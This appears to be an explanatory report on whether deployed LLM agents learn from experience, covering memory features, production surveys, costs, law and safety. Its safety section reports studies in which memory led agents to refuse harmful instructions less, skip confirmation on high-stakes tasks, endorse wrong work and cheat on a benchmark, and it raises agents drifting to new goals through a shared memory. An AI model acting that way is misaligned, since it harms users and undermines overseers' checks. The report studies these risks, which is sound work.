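### What the survey of belief-based agents counted

The research literature seems to support the claim. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 works, 46 of which use machine learning to represent an agent's beliefs, and concluded that few of those 46 support online learning. Their table lists seven that do (15%). About 30 of the 46 use large language models, but only two of those are among the seven.

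However, the criterion is narrow, because a work gets a tick only if the machine learning model itself keeps training inside the agent. *Reflexion* gets a cross, although Agiollo and Omicini describe its written feedback as a memory that acts as the agent's belief base. At least four other works with a cross use a language model to update beliefs from stored experience. The marks may also not be fully consistent. Agiollo and Omicini describe *Retroformer* as fine-tuning its planning model on rewards from the environment but give it a cross, perhaps because that training happens before use. The 15% is therefore an estimate of the share of systems that train a model while in use, and many more can change what they believe.

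The survey also says that only a small number of the works on updating beliefs have public code. Its table lists code for 12 of these 27 works, and for 24 of all 46. The belief-updating works without code are mostly older, with all 11 from before 2023 lacking it, compared with 4 of the 16 later ones.

There is much less research on belief revision, where new information contradicts an existing belief. Agiollo and Omicini found only seven works, most of which turn observations into beliefs without resolving conflicts between them. Three of the seven support online learning, but none of those three uses a language model.

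### What teams run in production

Papers are a poor guide to what companies deploy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that build deployed agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot.

| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The team uses off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights | 70% | 14 of 20 interviewed teams |
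| The team uses closed models | 85% | 17 of 20 interviewed teams |
| People write the system prompt, alone or with a model's help | 79% | 53 survey answers |
| A program optimises the system prompt | 9% | 53 survey answers |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |

The 70% comes from the interviews with 20 teams, not the larger survey. The researchers found these teams by starting from their own professional networks, so the sample wasn't random, and they present the results as qualitative evidence rather than estimates of how common each practice is. Even with a random sample of 20, the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The 74% is the share of teams that use human checks, not the share that rely mainly on them, because the question allowed several answers. In the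 same question, 52% said they use a language model as a judge.

An agent's prompt can change even if its weights don't. Anthropic distinguishes prompt engineering (writing good instructions) from context engineering (managing all the information that reaches the model). For example, a booking agent could start every session with the same page of human-written instructions, followed by notes it wrote last week. It would count towards both the 70% and the 79% in the table, even though it learns from experience.

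### Which products learn by default

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents as it stood in early 2026. The table combines its findings with what is known about products from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| System | What carries over between sessions | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Memories from conversations | The product saves and loads them automatically |
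| Claude Code | Notes on corrections and discoveries | The model writes them by default |
| Codex CLI | Memories extracted from past sessions | A background program extracts and merges them |
| Gemini CLI, Cline | Rules and facts in a file | The model writes them when it calls a tool |
| OpenCode | Complete session histories | The program saves them so that users can resume |
| Aider, OpenHands | Settings or project instructions | A person writes them |
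| SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent, AutoCodeRover, DARS-Agent | No lessons | Each run starts fresh |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | Files in a memory store | The agent writes them if a developer has attached a store |

ChatGPT, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cline can all save new information without a person writing it down. The source code doesn't show how many Codex users have the background program switched on. OpenCode saves session histories so that a user can continue an old session, but it doesn't draw lessons from them for new sessions.

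Most of the agents that start fresh exist to run benchmarks, which treat each task as independent. OpenHands is an exception, because many developers also use it for everyday work.

Pan and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 teams had written their own agent loop, which has no memory until someone adds one. Frameworks don't necessarily change this. LangGraph, for example, provides a store for long-term memory, but the store stays empty until the developer's code writes to it. Some agents probably keep a fixed prompt because nobody has decided otherwise.

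A product can also have a memory and rarely benefit from it. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) argues that models seldom consult a memory on their own, and notes that Anthropic's memory tool adds an instruction in capital letters to check the memory before doing anything else. It also cites a benchmark in which models found it much harder to follow a standing rule at the right moment than to recall a stated fact. The booking agent might recite the rule about testing with a date after the 12th and still forget it during a new search. The paper's remedy is to give each memory a trigger, such as a file name or an event, and have ordinary code insert the memory when the trigger occurs. Lenton and colleagues' results show the drawback of leaving this to the model, since three agent programs with built-in memory saved nothing measurable as shipped.

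By late 2026, the premise that most deployed agents stay fixed holds for their weights, with exceptions such as Cursor's frequent retraining. It no longer holds for text in several major chat and coding products. It was probably true in 2025 of the business agents that Pan and colleagues studied, but their published figures don't establish how many had a memory, and the data are a year old.

### Reliability, testing and weak feedback

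Reliability is the main reason teams give for simple designs. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority. A fixed agent is easier to check because the team runs the same version that passed the tests. An agent that can hold any combination of 20 notes has 2^20 possible memories, just over a million. Most of those notes won't affect each other, but a tester can't know in advance which ones will.

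Many teams also have no tests to repeat after each change. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams worked without a benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. When people do the checking, an agent that rewrites its memory every day either gives them more to check or runs unchecked.

Daly sets a stricter standard in *Context Engineering for Commercial Agent Systems*, arguing that a team can't safely debug or develop a system it can't replay deterministically. Few agents on hosted models could meet this standard, since their output can vary even at a temperature of zero, but a fixed prompt removes one source of variation.

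Slow feedback is another obstacle. A coding agent can often run tests within seconds. Pan and colleagues contrast this with insurance agents, whose mistakes may show up only later, as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. By then the agent may have repeated the mistake in many other cases.

Even feedback that arrives quickly may not show what to change. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap*. Teams collected evaluation results but often couldn't use them to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval or the model. Giving the agent a memory adds another possible cause of failure. An agent that learns without supervision has to make this diagnosis itself on every task, with less information than the team has.

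These are strong reasons not to let an agent draw broad lessons without review, but they are weaker for facts the agent can easily test, such as a date format.

A compromise is to let the agent learn which of several tested designs to use. In *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe*, Paul (2026) treats a production agent as a frozen model inside a harness, which consists of the prompt template, tools, memory, planning strategy and checks around the model. A program learns to choose among a small, fixed set of harness actions that people can read. One method usually picks the option with the best results so far but tries a random one with a small probability ε. The reward combines success with compliance, cost, speed and a penalty for unsupported claims.

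An agent that chooses among three prompts, two sets of tools, two ways of retrieving information and two checking policies has 24 possible combinations, few enough to test before release. But it can't learn anything outside those options. If none of the prompts mentions writing dates with the day first, the agent won't learn to do so by choosing among them.

### Closed models and the cost of learning

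A team using a closed model can reach it only through the provider's interface, so it can't add memory slots to the model's layers or load its own adapter. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used closed models, partly by choice. Teams told Pan and colleagues that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and has to be repeated when the underlying model changes. Five teams used supervised fine-tuning, two of them consistently, and one used a model trained with reinforcement learning.

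The objection that lessons are lost when a model is replaced is weaker if they are stored as text. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents with frozen weights learned from feedback produced during their ordinary work, and that the stored lessons remained useful when moved between models in either direction. A company could therefore keep the lessons when it replaces its model. But hand-written prompts can also stop working when the model changes. One team studied by Pan and colleagues kept running older models beside newer ones because its prompts and tests depended on how the older ones behaved.

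Training separate weights for each customer takes a lot of storage if each customer needs a full copy of the model. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 GB, so a thousand copies would need 16,000 GB. Adapters with 0.8% as many parameters would need only 128 GB in total, which is manageable, but testing a thousand different adapters after every update is harder than storing them.

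Changing a prompt also has a cost, because the discount that providers give for cached input applies only up to the first token that differs. The savings in the ACE test with GPT-5.1 imply that a cached token cost a tenth of the normal price. Suppose an agent calls the model 30 times in a session, each prompt begins with the same 50,000 tokens, and normal input costs $3 per million tokens (a made-up price). If we ignore the rest of the prompt and any charge for writing to the cache, the cost depends on when the beginning changes:

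| When the beginning of the prompt changes | Cost per session |
|---|---|
| Never, and the cache is already filled | $0.45 |
| Once, before the session | $0.59 |
| Before every call | $4.50 |

Updating notes between sessions therefore adds about 30% to the cost in this example, while rewriting them before every call makes the start of the prompt ten times as expensive. Placing the notes after the fixed instructions reduces the added cost further. *Inside the Scaffold* describes a similar saving in SWE-agent, which can wait several steps before shortening old observations again, so the start of the prompt stays the same in between.

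These costs hardly matter to many teams. Those that Pan and colleagues interviewed said running costs were negligible compared with the cost of the experts whose work the agent supports. Cost is a good reason to avoid constant rewriting or a separate model for each customer, but not to reject an occasional note.

### Privacy and the law

In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Some teams, including one that handles medical records, protect this data with contracts that forbid the model provider to train on it. Such a contract stops the provider from learning from that team's use, but it doesn't necessarily stop the team from keeping notes on its own servers.

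Notes can still leak between customers. If several customers share one store, the agent might load one customer's negotiated hotel rates while working for a competitor. Daly lists keeping customers' data separate among the requirements for commercial agents. Giving each customer a separate store solves most of the problem, but it also stops customers from benefiting from each other's lessons. Requests to delete personal data are another reason to prefer notes to weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the methods for removing facts from weights immature. According to the survey, most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect because facts in weights are hard to audit, delete and update.

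The law discourages open-ended learning in some fields but doesn't forbid it. The European Union's AI Act includes systems that adapt after deployment in its definition of AI systems, and its recitals describe this adaptation as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. That seems broad enough to include a text memory. The strictest rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. If such a system continues to learn after sale, Article 15 requires its developers to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

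Under Article 43, a high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and needs a new one after a substantial modification. A change that results from continued learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The plan can include updates the software makes automatically.

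Both arrangements suit changes with known limits, such as retraining a scan-reading program on images from a new scanner and releasing it only if its accuracy stays above a set level. If an agent can write any note, its developer can't describe the changes in advance. The developer could allow only certain kinds of notes and test each one, but that would make the agent somewhat less flexible.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that governance frameworks, including the AI Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment. Much of the Act does rely on checks before sale, but its drafters also considered systems that keep learning, as Articles 15 and 43 show. Law is unlikely to be the main reason most agents keep a fixed prompt. Only 17% of the practitioners in Pan and colleagues' survey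 ranked compliance as their top priority, and an ordinary hotel-booking agent is neither a medical device nor an obvious high-risk system.

### Whether better models make lessons unnecessary

A lesson that compensates for a model's weakness may be useless once a better model arrives. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no drop in performance on its coding evaluations. Detailed rules can also hold a capable model back. A team that expects a new model every few months may reasonably prefer to wait for the next one instead of building a system to collect such lessons.

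A better model still lacks information that it hasn't been given. *Magnolia* (2026), an agent framework for computational chemistry, illustrates this. Its researchers replayed tasks from their own projects with the memory on and off. One task was to set up a simulation of how molecules bind, and the researchers graded the agent's work on ten checks. All four runs with memory passed every check, while two runs without it passed one and four.

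The missing facts were the project's own conventions, which could not be derived from chemistry. When the researchers pasted those facts into the prompt, the agent passed the checks that had separated the two conditions, so the failures came from missing knowledge rather than weak reasoning. The test covered only four tasks, and in one of them a run without memory worked out the required convention. The test also doesn't show that an agent has to write the notes, because a person could have put the same conventions in a fixed prompt.

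The value of learning thus depends on how many local facts an agent needs and how often they change. A person can easily maintain a page of conventions but could not keep up with hundreds of services that each change their formats without notice.

### Safety after release

Developers normally train a model to behave safely, test it and then release it. A model that learns in use keeps changing after the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the risk with an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights based on user satisfaction. When the assistant refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. Giving in usually pleases the user, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though no one is attacking it. The same weights hold its coding skills and its safety training, so nothing protects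 one from changes to the other.

Learning could also change an agent's goals, as well as its willingness to refuse. Feedback rewards success at the job, which isn't always the same as honesty or caution. Over months, an agent might reason about what it should be trying to achieve, save its conclusion and act on it in later sessions. If many copies share one memory, they could all adopt the new goal. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) is an early statement of the general concern. "Alignment" here means that a system pursues what its developers intend.

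The evidence so far is about behaviour, and much of it comes from agents whose weights never changed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent built on a large Qwen3 model before and after it accumulated strategies from its own work. With those strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With a second memory design, several models behaved unsafely in some cases, but none did without the memory.

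*The Memory Trap* (2026) shows how harmless requests can have this effect. After a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, the agent later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. Agents that had been asked to be kind endorsed incorrect work. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, stronger Claude models cheated more when they had a memory. The experiments used mostly one family of models and fairly short scenarios designed to reveal harm, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

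The effect is hard to measure over a long period because the tasks change too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied harmless memories that build up over many tasks. The measured risk could rise both for agents with a memory and for agents without one, so an evaluator again has to compare runs with and without memory.

The usual reply is that people can read a text memory. According to *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the risk depends most on whether people can interpret what the agent has stored and whether they keep enough control over updates, and a file of notes can allow both.

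*MemoSync* (2026) shows how inspection could work in practice. After a coding agent finishes a turn, a separate branch of the conversation reviews what happened and labels each memory that was in the context as changing the agent's behaviour, violated by the agent, irrelevant, or having no visible effect. The developer can correct a memory, limit it to certain projects or make it compulsory in the next turn. The review doesn't depend on the agent reporting which memories it used, but the reviewer runs in the same agent software, so it may miss some of the same things as the agent.

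Readable notes are an advantage, but reading a note may not reveal its risk. "The user doesn't want to confirm deletions" looks harmless, but it becomes dangerous when the agent applies it to a customer database instead of a folder of temporary files. The note needs to state where it applies, and a test needs to check that the agent respects that limit. Ding and colleagues add that without a log of which entries led to an action, an auditor can read the current memory but has to guess what caused the action.

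Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose testing how an agent changes as well as how it behaves at release. An evaluator would put the agent through long periods of simulated use, pausing its learning at intervals to measure its abilities and tendencies. The proposal covers learning within a session, text memories and weight updates. The tests could be less informative if small differences in early experience lead to very different behaviour later, or if an agent settles into a stable pattern that the simulation never reached. The researchers also recommend mechanisms to pause or undo learning.

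The safety argument is therefore strongest for agents that can delete data, spend money or use other people's credentials, especially if they learn by updating their weights. If an agent only suggests hotels and the user makes the final choice, a bad lesson does less damage and the user may notice it.

### When to choose each design

| Design | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | The relevant facts fit on a page and rarely change, feedback is slow or ambiguous, or a mistake would be serious |
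| Notes that a person approves | The agent meets local facts that its instructions lack, and someone has time to check them |
| Notes that the agent saves by itself | Feedback is quick and reliable, actions are reversible, and each customer has a separate store |
| Weight updates | The lesson is a general skill, the company controls the weights, and it has plenty of feedback and a good set of tests |

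An agent can combine these designs. The booking agent could keep fixed rules about payments and cancellations, save date formats by itself after testing them, and ask a person to approve any lesson that would apply to more than one service. It should also keep its raw episodes, because repeatedly rewriting its notes can damage them.

Whether a lesson is worth saving depends on how often it will be useful. If checking a note takes a person ten minutes and each repeated mistake wastes two, the note has to prevent five mistakes to make up for the time spent checking it. An agent that uses the hotel search every day will reach that point within a week. But if it uses the search once a year and the service changes its format every two years, the note will be out of date after preventing about two mistakes.
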